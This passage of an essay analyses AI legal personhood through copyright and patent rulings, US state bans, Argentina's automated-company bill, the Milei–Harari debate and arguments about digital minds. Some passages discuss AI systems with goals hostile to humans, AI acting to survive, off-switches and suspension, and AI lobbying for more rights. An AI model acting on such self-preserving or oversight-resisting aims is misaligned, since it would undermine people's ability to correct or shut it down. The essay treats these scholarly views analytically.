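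In the appeal, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a unanimous panel that the Copyright Act requires a human author. She relied on the rest of the Act to interpret the word "author", much as Justice Souter relied on context in the case about the prisoners' council. The Act gives the copyright first to the author, and a machine can't own property. It usually measures the length of a copyright from the author's death, and it lets a surviving spouse inherit some of the author's rights.

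Only the clue about property depends on legal personhood. If Congress let the Creativity Machine own property, the program would still have no lifespan and no surviving spouse. Companies are legal persons, but a company counts as the author of its employees' work only because a special rule in the Act treats it as one. Thaler could therefore have proved that his program was a legal person, or even conscious, and still have lost.

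The court also didn't have to judge whether the program was creative. Thaler had acknowledged that the picture "lacks human authorship", so only the meaning of the Act was in dispute. Millett's ruling doesn't prevent people from claiming copyright in work they make with AI as a tool. The Supreme Court didn't endorse her ruling by declining to hear the case, though Hiltzik infers that it agreed with her.

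### Can a machine be an inventor?

Thaler also filed patent applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor of both.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court rejected patent applications that named an AI system as the inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023 under the Patents Act 1977. Lord Kitchin explained that the court was interpreting that Act, not deciding whether the law should protect inventions that machines make on their own.

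An Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, ruling that DABUS could be the inventor and that Thaler, as its owner, could hold the patent. He reasoned that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can refer to a person or a thing. He didn't think that DABUS was a legal person or could own a patent. Five appeal judges unanimously overruled him the following year, reading the Australian statute as giving a patent to a human inventor or to somebody whose claim comes from one. South Africa did grant Thaler a patent, but its patent office doesn't examine whether applications meet the substantive legal requirements, so the grant is weak evidence of what a South African court would decide.

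Beach and the judges who overruled him agreed about what DABUS was and what it could own. They disagreed about the meaning of "inventor" in a patent statute, a question neither side needed a theory of minds to answer.

### Asking Claude for legal help

A criminal case from February 2026 looks more like a ruling about what AI systems are. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive whom prosecutors accuse of looting $150 million from his company, had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for help with his defence strategy. The FBI seized written records of the exchanges. Heppner, who pleaded not guilty, argued that they were confidential, like conversations with a lawyer.

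Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed. According to Hiltzik, he reasoned that Claude is not an attorney, that Anthropic's terms of use let the company collect and disclose what users write, and that Heppner was not asking Claude for legal advice. Rakoff also wrote that the privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which could not exist between a user and Claude.

That last remark would exclude every machine, but Heppner would have lost even without it. If he had sent the same questions to a well-read friend who wasn't a lawyer, his messages would not have been privileged either, even though the friend is a person.

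### The American bans

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in 2022. The statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" shall not be granted personhood. It preserves the status of cities, corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. It does not define artificial intelligence or mention minds, and it appears among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit.

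North Dakota followed in 2023 with a similar exclusion in its general definition of "person". Utah's 2024 law stops any government entity in the state from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*.

By the summer of 2026, legislators in twelve states had introduced bills to bar AI personhood, declare AI systems non-conscious or do something related, and four states had passed them, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of these bills. It names Tennessee as the fourth. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending at the end of June, although Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) had reported a vote of 93 to 2 for it in April. At least three states, and probably four, therefore have a ban in force.

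The sponsors of the early bans were mostly reacting to campaigns for the rights of rivers and other natural objects, rather than to AI. In November 2024, for example, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. State representative Hunter Abell responded with a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill included AI because it copied Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, which also covers weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

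*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on embryos and AI, notes that Idaho and Utah both have laws suggesting that embryos are people, and that they justify this by genetics. It objects that a genetic test can't explain why both states also treat corporations as legal persons. Being human therefore can't be the whole criterion in these states. The second sentence of Idaho's statute exempts corporations, which makes the statute workable but gives no reason for treating a corporation and an AI system differently.

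Since 2025, bills against non-human personhood have focused more on AI, and their sponsors often say they want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, compared AI to a hammer and gave the example of a company that blames a crash on its self-driving car, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Oklahoma's House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a law under which AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

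These are two separate rules, and the one about shields serves the sponsors' purpose better. A delivery driver is a person, but if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer usually has to pay as well. Similarly, making an AI system a person would not automatically excuse its maker. If the system is denied that status, a crash victim would still need some other rule, such as the law on defective products, to hold the maker liable.

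### Legislating about consciousness

Some bills go further and make claims about AI minds. Ohio's House Bill 469, according to The Regulatory Review, would have the law treat every AI system as lacking consciousness, self-awareness and "similar traits of living beings". A Missouri bill declares AI systems "non-sentient entities". When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio bill's sponsor answered "imago dei", the doctrine that humans are made in God's image.

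A legislature can decide what counts as a person in its courts, but it can't settle by law whether a system is conscious. It can exclude AI systems from personhood without making any claim about what they experience, as Idaho does. Ohio's declaration that AI systems aren't conscious wouldn't by itself explain their exclusion, because Ohio treats companies as persons even though companies aren't conscious.

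The Regulatory Review criticizes all of these laws because none of them expires after a set time or requires lawmakers to look at the science again. It says they close the question permanently, which is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal a statute by an ordinary vote. But somebody would have to campaign for repeal, whereas if a ban expired after ten years, legislators would have to vote again to keep it.

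A court might also strike down one of the bans. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the chimpanzee and elephant cases, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in late June. New York's highest court told the organisation to take its arguments to the legislature, but it also said that courts ultimately decide the scope of habeas corpus. If Utah's judges take the same view of their own powers, they may find that a statute forbidding them to recognise new persons violates the separation of powers, regardless of their views on AI.

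### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced the opposite policy in a Financial Times article on 3 June 2026. Argentina would create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) quotes Milei as saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

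Argentina's government had already sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law. The bill defines an "automated company" as one that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and doesn't need employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. If those systems cause damage, the company pays out of its own assets. An official told elDiarioAR (*El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*) that the aim was to persuade developers to set up in Argentina, and cited Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands as precedents.

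The bill would not make an AI system a legal person. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, the company would hold the rights, duties and assets, and a program such as ChatGPT would have none. The café chain's subsidiary would work the same way.

Readers disagree about how many humans the original draft required. Corporate lawyers cited in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, whose analysis iProfesional describes, thought the text allowed AI agents to fill the board. A second type of company in the bill, governed by rules in software, would need a human representative to sign documents. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its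 obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

### Milei and Harari

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the Financial Times on 8 June, under the headline "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood". La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei* (2026) reports that he had warned in January that governments might do this one day, and wrote that he had not expected it to happen four months later. According to the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, his main argument is that legal personhood would give an AI system a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, while no human would answer for what it did and the threat of prison would not deter it.

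Milei had compared his companies to the Dutch East India Company, a pioneer of limited liability. Harari pointed out that the Dutch company had also burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region for its own profit. He warned that Argentina could become an "AI-state", whose inhabitants live under the rule of non-human corporations.

Milei answered on 18 June in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He described legal personhood as a way to give an organisation its own assets and bring its legal relations together in one place. He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, people have more need to know which assets they can claim. He also said that the Dutch company was dangerous because the state had given it an army and the power to govern territory, neither of which an ordinary company has.

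Harari said that an AI system would be reckless because nobody could imprison it, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death. These claims are compatible, because fear of bankruptcy may keep a rich company careful, but a company about to fail has little left to lose and may gamble or cheat to survive. Milei thought the claims contradicted each other and concluded that AI-run firms would probably be more cautious than human ones.

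Harari and Milei were also partly arguing about different things. Harari's headline is about giving personhood to AI agents, while the bill gives it to companies that such agents run. Milei's side also blurred the distinction. His official statement denies that giving legal personality to "an AI company" would bring about the Terminator's Judgment Day, but the version quoted in Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* has "AI agents" instead. Harari's worry about accountability applies in either case, because neither a company nor a program can go to prison. But an agent that only runs a company has no claim to its money, and whoever can lawfully replace the agent still controls the company.

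### The bill stalls

The objection about accountability had some effect in Argentina's Senate. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party there, announced changes that would require automated companies to have humans responsible for them. C5N reports in *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* that more than thirty campaign groups later complained that the changes had not appeared and asked her to drop automated companies altogether. A judge, Julián Benito Flores, told the committee that a person must always answer for the algorithm.

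Pessarini writes in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that the bill was still in committee in late September. She adds that the academic proposal behind it, by technology executive Emiliano Kargieman, included insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who would share liability. Critics say the bill doesn't specify these safeguards.

Congress is unlikely to pass the companies law this year. The government has called an extraordinary session for December, and El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026) explains that in such a session Congress may take up only the matters on the government's list. The companies law is not among the eleven matters that Ámbito lists in *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026).

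Neither Argentina's bill nor Idaho's ban includes a test of intelligence or awareness. Argentine officials want investment, while the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wants companies to pay for the harm their products do. Lawmakers can write a workable law for either purpose without deciding what a mind is, which fits Dewey's view that "person" means what the law makes it mean.

### A company without members

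Shawn Bayern's method might let an American founder leave an AI system in charge of a company with no members under existing company statutes. The hard step is the founder's withdrawal, because under a model statute that a number of American states have adopted, a limited liability company dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, and that the founder can exclude it in the company's operating agreement before leaving.

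That reading of the words is plausible because the model statute lists the rules that an agreement can't change, and this rule isn't on the list. But a judge could answer, as Justice Souter did about the prisoners' council, that the legislature evidently had something else in mind. Lawmakers made these rules flexible to help people run businesses, and probably never considered a business with no people in it. No court appears to have decided the question.

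Idaho's ban on personhood for artificial intelligence might not prevent a company from following a program's instructions. Such a company is still a company, and Idaho recognised companies long before July 2022. A judge could hold that recognising this one would amount to giving personhood to the program, but would then have to decide how much human control a company needs, because the statute doesn't mention control.

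## Do the objections weaken the case for making digital minds legal persons?

An AI system that runs a company still has no rights of its own. Some scholars and campaigners want to go further and make digital minds themselves legal persons. A digital mind is an AI system that has a mind, or is assumed to have one for the sake of argument. Some argue from moral status that if a digital mind can suffer, the law should protect it for its own sake. Others argue that personhood would be useful to humans, for example by giving accident victims someone to sue. A third argument draws an analogy with companies and rivers, which are already legal persons. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not affect the others.

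In 1992, Solum separated moral status from usefulness by imagining two legal disputes. In one, somebody wants to appoint an AI system as a trustee, to manage money for another person's benefit. In the other, an AI system claims the rights that the US Constitution gives to individuals. A court choosing a trustee needs to know whether the system will invest sensibly and pay on time, and it hardly matters whether the system feels anything. But if a system asks a court to stop its owner from deleting it, what it feels may matter a great deal. Solum wanted to find out which philosophical claims about machine minds make a practical difference to legal decisions. He also warned against moving too easily from a legal conclusion to a moral one, because the law may be wrong.

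Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, draws a similar distinction between instrumental reasons for personhood, such as convenience and accountability, and inherent reasons, which concern moral worth. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none is required to, and that all should refrain for now.

### A mind that can suffer

According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, legislators in Idaho and Utah who barred AI systems from personhood apparently thought that only *Homo sapiens* should qualify, and that extending it to anything else would dilute human rights. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes the legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who think that denying personhood to autonomous AI agents would be at best "chauvinistic".

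If "legal person" only means whatever has legal rights and duties, the definition doesn't help legislators decide whether to make a program a legal person, because it could apply to a program as easily as to a hospital corporation. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, points out in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that US law has never had a single definition of who counts as a person, and calls the concept flexible and political.

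But the emptiness objection also means that the digital mind's lawyer can't argue that the system is conscious, that it is therefore a person, and that it may therefore vote. Babies and companies are legal persons, and neither can vote. A system's capacity to feel pain is a reason to forbid people to cause it pain, but it has little bearing on whether the system should vote.

This partly answers Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), which warns that AI systems with the vote would soon outnumber human voters because anyone can copy them. That is a good reason to deny them the vote, but not to deny them every right. Hoel also expects that AI systems with almost any rights would use them to campaign for more, and that they would be persuasive. This political prediction is harder to answer.

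Even classifying a digital mind as a natural person would not settle whether officials could switch it off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, assume that such a mind would have a right to continued existence, and argue that American courts could still allow a compulsory off-switch. Their argument depends on the difference between deleting a system and suspending it, which keeps its weights and current state in storage so that it can be restarted. Suspension therefore restricts the system's liberty without ending its existence, and courts already let officials restrict human liberty through quarantine and pre-trial detention if they follow a fair procedure.

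The comparison works for a week-long suspension. If officials kept a digital mind in storage for two hundred years, its weights would be safe, but everyone it knew would be dead and its plans would be pointless. A right to continued existence would therefore need to limit how long a suspension can last, or at least require regular reviews.

#### Does the law create persons or recognise them?

Some writers reject the claim that the word "person" is empty. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, divide legal persons into two kinds. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, but merely recognises human beings as persons, and their rights as persons rest on facts about their nature. They call this recognition "legal identity", and for a human being it usually begins with a birth certificate. They think some advanced AI systems might one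 day belong with human beings instead of companies.

Alexander and colleagues' view lets the abolitionist of 1850 say that enslaved people already were persons and that the law had failed to recognise it, which Leibo and colleagues' theory did not. But being told she was a person would not have helped an enslaved woman sue her master, because the courts would still have turned her away. When Alexander and colleagues say that the law recognises human beings, they are mostly describing what the law ought to do. The emptiness objection is about what the legal term means, so it doesn't affect that claim.

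The argument from moral status also avoids circularity if the evidence of consciousness comes from outside the law. A scientist who examines how a system processes information doesn't need to know whether it can sue. Some of the other criteria that scholars propose are less independent. Alexander and Simon suggest six for an AI system to be a natural person:

- It can reason.
- It is autonomous.
- It keeps the same identity over time.
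- It is sentient or conscious.
- It is robustly inclined to act morally.
- It can make and keep promises.

They leave open which of these are strictly necessary. The one about promises could exclude a digital mind in the same circular way that past practice excluded Gwyneth Bebb, the would-be solicitor. If the law won't hold a system to its contracts, the system has little chance to build a record of keeping them. Researchers could avoid this by testing whether the system keeps promises that have no legal force.

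#### Stricter tests for machines than for people

The list is more vulnerable to the charge of inconsistency. A newborn can't reason or keep promises, and a lifelong swindler isn't inclined to act morally, but both are natural persons. Alexander and Simon reply that being human is enough for a human to qualify. They also reject, as speciesist, the idea that only humans can have rights. The two positions are compatible if being human is only one of two sufficient grounds, as in Judge Fahey's approach to chimpanzees.

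A legislature might reasonably demand more of AI systems because they could be dangerous, but that reason concerns human safety, not what a digital mind deserves. If two digital minds can suffer equally, they have the same claim not to be tormented, even if only one of them keeps its promises.

Chesterman would wait to make a machine a legal person until it demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts as it does. Infants don't feel obligation or explain their actions, so his standard faces the same objection as the New York courts' duties test unless he treats being human as a separate ground.

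A baby is more likely to meet the standard in *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), although the paper also connects personhood with rationality. Its test for natural personhood requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can be strongly pleasant or unpleasant. An entity deserves natural personhood because of what it is, whereas the law gives juristic personhood to companies for practical reasons. Hoel and Aguirre think today's neural networks are probably not conscious. They argue that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms.

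Unity matters more for some rights than for others. If a system ran as a thousand copies that each existed for a minute, it would be hard to say which copy owned a bank account or had made a promise. But if each copy spent its minute in agony, that would be terrible whether or not the copies formed one lasting person. Hoel and Aguirre's test is therefore reasonable for property and contracts, but too strict for protection against cruelty.

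They also recommend building "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning neural networks designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If engineers knew how to do this, it would prevent the problem in new systems, but it would not help any conscious system already built.

#### When nobody can tell

Scientists don't agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine, so nobody can predict how a court would rule. The objection from unstated criteria applies here, but the court could still be right, just as a doctor with no test for pain may be right that a patient is in pain.

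Forrest suggests that if people can't tell whether an AI system is sentient, "the ethical tie" should go to the AI. She uses "sentience" unusually, to mean some combination of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and awareness of oneself and one's place in the world. A system could perhaps have all of this and feel nothing, in which case it is less obvious why it should get the benefit of the doubt.

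Forrest's rule is also more attractive for some rights than for others. If a legislature forbids tormenting a system that turns out to feel nothing, people lose very little. But Forrest warns that giving the same system unlimited freedom of speech could expose them to manipulation on a huge scale. Doubt about consciousness is therefore a good reason to grant, one at a time, protections that burden people little, but a poor reason to grant a status that brings many rights at once.

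### Personhood as a tool

People who argue that legal personhood for AI would be useful don't have to claim that any AI system is conscious. In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) separate the question of AI rights from consciousness and moral personhood. They discuss an argument that such rights could counterbalance the power of the companies that control AI systems.

Another argument for personhood is that it could make people safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that human-level AI systems will by default have goals that people don't share, and that the resulting competition could turn violent. They argue that letting these systems own property and make enforceable contracts would give them something to gain from cooperating. President Milei has argued that personhood would also make AI-run entities easier to govern, since officials could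 monitor and fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026).

These reasons don't depend on what "person" means, so the emptiness objection doesn't weaken them. It only narrows the conclusion to the particular rights and duties that each reason supports. If accident victims need compensation, that supports a fund and a duty to pay from it. If an AI system needs a reason to cooperate, that supports property and contract rights, but not a right to vote. Bayern (2016) notes that being a person in private law has no logical connection with having constitutional protections. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, similarly distinguishes the "thin" personhood of a company or river from the "thick" personhood of a human being.

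#### Ten thousand contracts

A court might be reasoning in a circle if it heard that an AI system had made ten thousand contracts and concluded that the system must be a person because only persons can make contracts. A legislature avoids this problem when it gives AI systems new powers because those powers would be useful.

Chesterman points out that software already makes trades on people's behalf. Laws such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, make the resulting contracts valid without treating the software as a person. He writes that the software counts as an extension of its user, much as a pen does. To "make" a contract can mean producing it or being bound by it. The ten thousand contracts show only that the system produced them. To hold the system bound by them, the court would first have to decide that the system can have legal duties, which is the point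 in dispute. The circularity objection therefore defeats this argument completely, however many contracts the system has made.

#### Who pays for the accident?

Legal personhood can benefit some people at others' expense. Chesterman writes that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to seek compensation from the car, which may own nothing.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care. He argues that AI entities differ from ordinary firms because they cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many entities that each have very little money.

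Suppose the law requires £10,000 of capital for each delivery robot, and a firm runs a hundred of them. If one company owns them all, it has £1 million, so a cyclist who suffers £1 million of harm when a robot hits her can recover all of it. If each robot is a separate legal person, the firm has put up the same total, but the cyclist can recover only the £10,000 held by the robot that hit her.

The firm also has less reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a £2,000 sensor would remove a 1% chance that a robot causes £1 million of harm. The sensor prevents £10,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. A single company would save that £10,000 itself. But if the robot is a separate person with only £10,000 to lose, the sensor saves just 1% of that, or £100, and a firm that cares only about money won't buy it.

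Zucca's second worry is that many AI entities run on the same model. If a faulty update makes all hundred robots crash on the same day, the victims may have £100 million of claims against £1 million of capital, whether the firm set up one company or a hundred. Insurers usually rely on accidents happening at different times, which they would not do with a shared defect like this.

The model's developer is in the best position to prevent such a defect, but Zucca says developers currently bear only a small part of the harm caused by defects in their models. He argues that the developer should bear nearly all the losses that the robots' owners can't pay. By comparison, the rules he cites require lenders to keep only 5% of the risk when they package loans and sell them to investors.

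Ordinary capital rules may not solve this problem. Insurance regulators use a standard under which a firm should hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. If a shared defect has a 0.1% chance of occurring in a year, the firm may meet this standard without holding any capital for it. Preventing the defect would then save the firm almost nothing.

Zucca leaves open the possibility that AI personhood could work. He would combine the liability of entities under common control, make developers pay for defects in their models, and judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as whether they keep firms solvent. A legislature that justifies personhood by its usefulness could write these conditions into a statute and so avoid the objection that the criteria are unstated. But the conditions would also remove much of the reason for making each robot a person, because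 the injured cyclist would collect from the whole fleet and the developer, as she could if the robots were ordinary property.

The arbitrariness objection, where "arbitrary" means unjust, is strongest when the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. A cyclist hit by a robot had no chance to check its bank balance beforehand, unlike a coffee roaster selling beans to a purchasing agent.

#### Rights for the company, no duties for the product

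Companies can seek rights without responsibilities even if AI systems are not legal persons. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. It also argued that the chatbot was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument. A ban on AI personhood would not have prevented the first argument, because it relied on the users' rights.

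Milei's claim that personhood makes AI easier to govern has a related weakness. Alexander and Simon agree that the state can switch off a company by dissolving it. But if Argentina dissolved an automated company, the AI agent running it might keep trading until somebody shut down the servers. A legislature could give officials the power to order that shutdown without making anything a legal person.

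### Companies and rivers as precedents

American courts often develop the law by comparing new cases with old ones, so lawyers for an AI system could begin with the existing law on companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) thinks they could make a plausible case this way.

The comparison proves that a legal person need not be human but, according to the emptiness objection, it proves nothing more. A company and an AI system aren't alike just because the law could give both the same label. The lawyers would need to show a similarity that matters to the right they are claiming. Chesterman thinks the comparison fails because a company is a group of human beings, and people can ultimately trace its decisions to them, whereas even an AI system's creators may be unable to explain what it does. This difference matters less for an Indian idol, which has no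 members.

Alexander and colleagues also reject the comparison with rivers. They argue that the legal person is always an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, never the river itself. Lawmakers, they reason, can create or abolish a legal person by passing a law, but can't do the same to a river. This argument doesn't work as it stands. A vote in Parliament can remove a prime minister but can't make a woman stop existing, and a woman can still be prime minister. Legal personhood may likewise be a status that the river has and could lose. Their account is more convincing as a description of how the arrangement works, since human guardians make all the decisions.

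#### Should a mistake be repeated?

The law can be accused of inconsistency if it treats companies as persons but not AI systems. That charge supports personhood for AI systems only if the law was right to make companies persons. If that was a mistake, the law could treat both equally by withdrawing personhood from companies.

Some critics think corporate personhood is a bad precedent. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, agree that corporate rights are the best comparison for robot rights, but count this against robot rights because, they argue, the most important effect of corporate rights has been to weaken the rights of workers, consumers and voters. Verso Books' *Two problems with personhood* traces the newer forms of legal personhood to the corporate one, which would make them all depend on a disputed precedent.

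It seems better to judge corporate rights one by one. Someone who opposes letting companies spend money on elections may still support letting them own property. The comparison with companies then supports giving an AI system any justified corporate right whose justification also applies to the system. A company's right to own property lets people trade with it without tracking down every shareholder. An AI system that only writes poems would not need property for this reason, but one that trades for its own account might.

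Solum thought that refusing rights to AI systems merely because they aren't human could resemble refusing rights to enslaved people because they weren't white. *Tool or Colleague?* says that he ultimately rejected this comparison but remained uncomfortable. Chesterman worries that it trivialises the achievement of human rights. The comparison also assumes what the argument from moral status has to prove. Enslaved people obviously suffered and wanted to be free, but nobody has shown that an AI system does either. Still, the comparison shows that lawmakers should not treat their own refusal to grant rights as evidence that AI systems can't be wronged.

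#### AI systems in charge of companies

The comparison with companies would become closer if states allowed companies run only by AI systems. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent. Hoel argues that the agent would then inherit all the rights companies have gained over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

"Inherit" is too strong, because running a company doesn't give anyone the company's rights. Justice Kennedy's reasoning in *Citizens United* relied on the citizens who make up a company, so it doesn't clearly apply to a company without human members. Still, if a human-owned company lets an AI agent decide its political spending, the agent can influence an election without having any rights. Hoel's practical worry therefore remains, but lawmakers could address it by regulating who may decide how a company spends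 money on politics.

Circular reasoning is also a danger here. If AI agents managed companies' property for years, they would show that they are competent. That may be one reason to let them own property, but it isn't evidence that the law already allowed them to.

Because courts seldom explain which features of a company matter, it is hard to predict whether they would accept a comparison between companies and digital minds. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor add that optimism about technology has encouraged debates about broad rights for AI systems, while more sceptical periods have narrowed the discussion to limited ones. Judges might therefore be more receptive to the same argument in one decade than in another. This makes it difficult to advise clients, but it doesn't show which judges would be right.

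### Rights and protections without personhood

Lawmakers could achieve many of the aims of AI personhood by other means.

| Aim | A rule that could achieve it | Would the AI system need legal powers of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent suffering | A welfare law that inspectors enforce | No |
| Compensate accident victims | Developer liability and compulsory insurance | No |
| Make AI-negotiated contracts reliable | A rule that the contracts bind the user | No |
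| Stop a dangerous system | A power to order its suspension | No |
| Let a digital mind pursue its own aims | Powers to own property, make contracts and sue | Yes |
| Give an AI system a reason to cooperate | Property and contracts that it can enforce | Yes |

Alexander and Simon note that many states protect animals as sentient beings without treating them as persons. A similar statute could forbid developers from causing a digital mind needless distress. Chesterman mentions laws against wantonly destroying social robots, but these might be meant to protect the feelings of people who watch. A law of that kind would do little to protect a program with no face or voice, even if it could suffer.

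Su and Teo discuss the objection that legal duties could do everything AI rights are supposed to do. On the interest theory, a duty that exists for a digital mind's benefit already gives it a right, so the two options differ less than they seem to. The practical difference is who can enforce the duty. Under many cruelty laws, an animal depends on a prosecutor who has the time and inclination to bring a case. The Bronx Zoo complied with every law on elephant care, so Happy's supporters had nothing to enforce under those laws.

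A legislature could deal with this by appointing a guardian to bring claims for digital minds, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. The guardian could ask a court to stop a developer from deleting a particular system, even if the system couldn't own property or make contracts. But somebody would have to pay the guardian and decide which systems it represents, and a developer should not be able to choose the guardian of its own product.

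*AI welfare vs. AI rights*, an online essay, argues that welfare protections would be inadequate for AI systems with at least the agency and intelligence of human adults. Like human adults, it argues, these systems would need the liberty to pursue their own interests as well as protection from harm. The history of marriage supports this, because coverture gave a wife some protection but left her husband in control of most of her affairs, and a husband's kindness didn't make up for that.

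The argument works only for a digital mind that has interests and can judge them better than a guardian could. People can often tell what a grown woman wants by asking her, but a developer can train an AI system to say it wants almost anything. Before letting such a system refuse a guardian's help, lawmakers would need a way to tell whether it has a settled preference or is only repeating what it was trained to say.

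Salib and Goldstein's proposal also requires powers that the AI system itself can use. A welfare law might keep a system from suffering, but it would give a self-interested system less reason to keep the peace because it wouldn't let the system profit from a bargain. Alexander and Simon doubt that corporate personhood would be enough when a system's survival is at stake, because a state can dissolve a company at its discretion. They think a system might cooperate reliably only if the law gave it rights that no state could revoke. Whether a real AI system would respond this way is an empirical question, and a legal promise would reassure it only if it expected humans to keep the promise.

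If the law gave a digital mind all these powers one by one, calling it a person would matter mainly for future laws. For example, if a legislature later passed a privacy law protecting every "person", a digital mind with only a list of separate powers would be left out unless the drafters remembered to include it. A digital mind with the general status would be covered unless a court found that the context required a narrower meaning, as the US Supreme Court did with the prisoners' council.

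This would be an advantage for a digital mind that can suffer, since legislators easily forget those who can't vote, but it would be a risk for an AI system that only buys coffee. The railroad companies of the 1880s relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which was meant to protect people freed from slavery. A legislature that wants an AI purchasing agent to have a bank account would do better to grant the account without declaring the agent a legal person.
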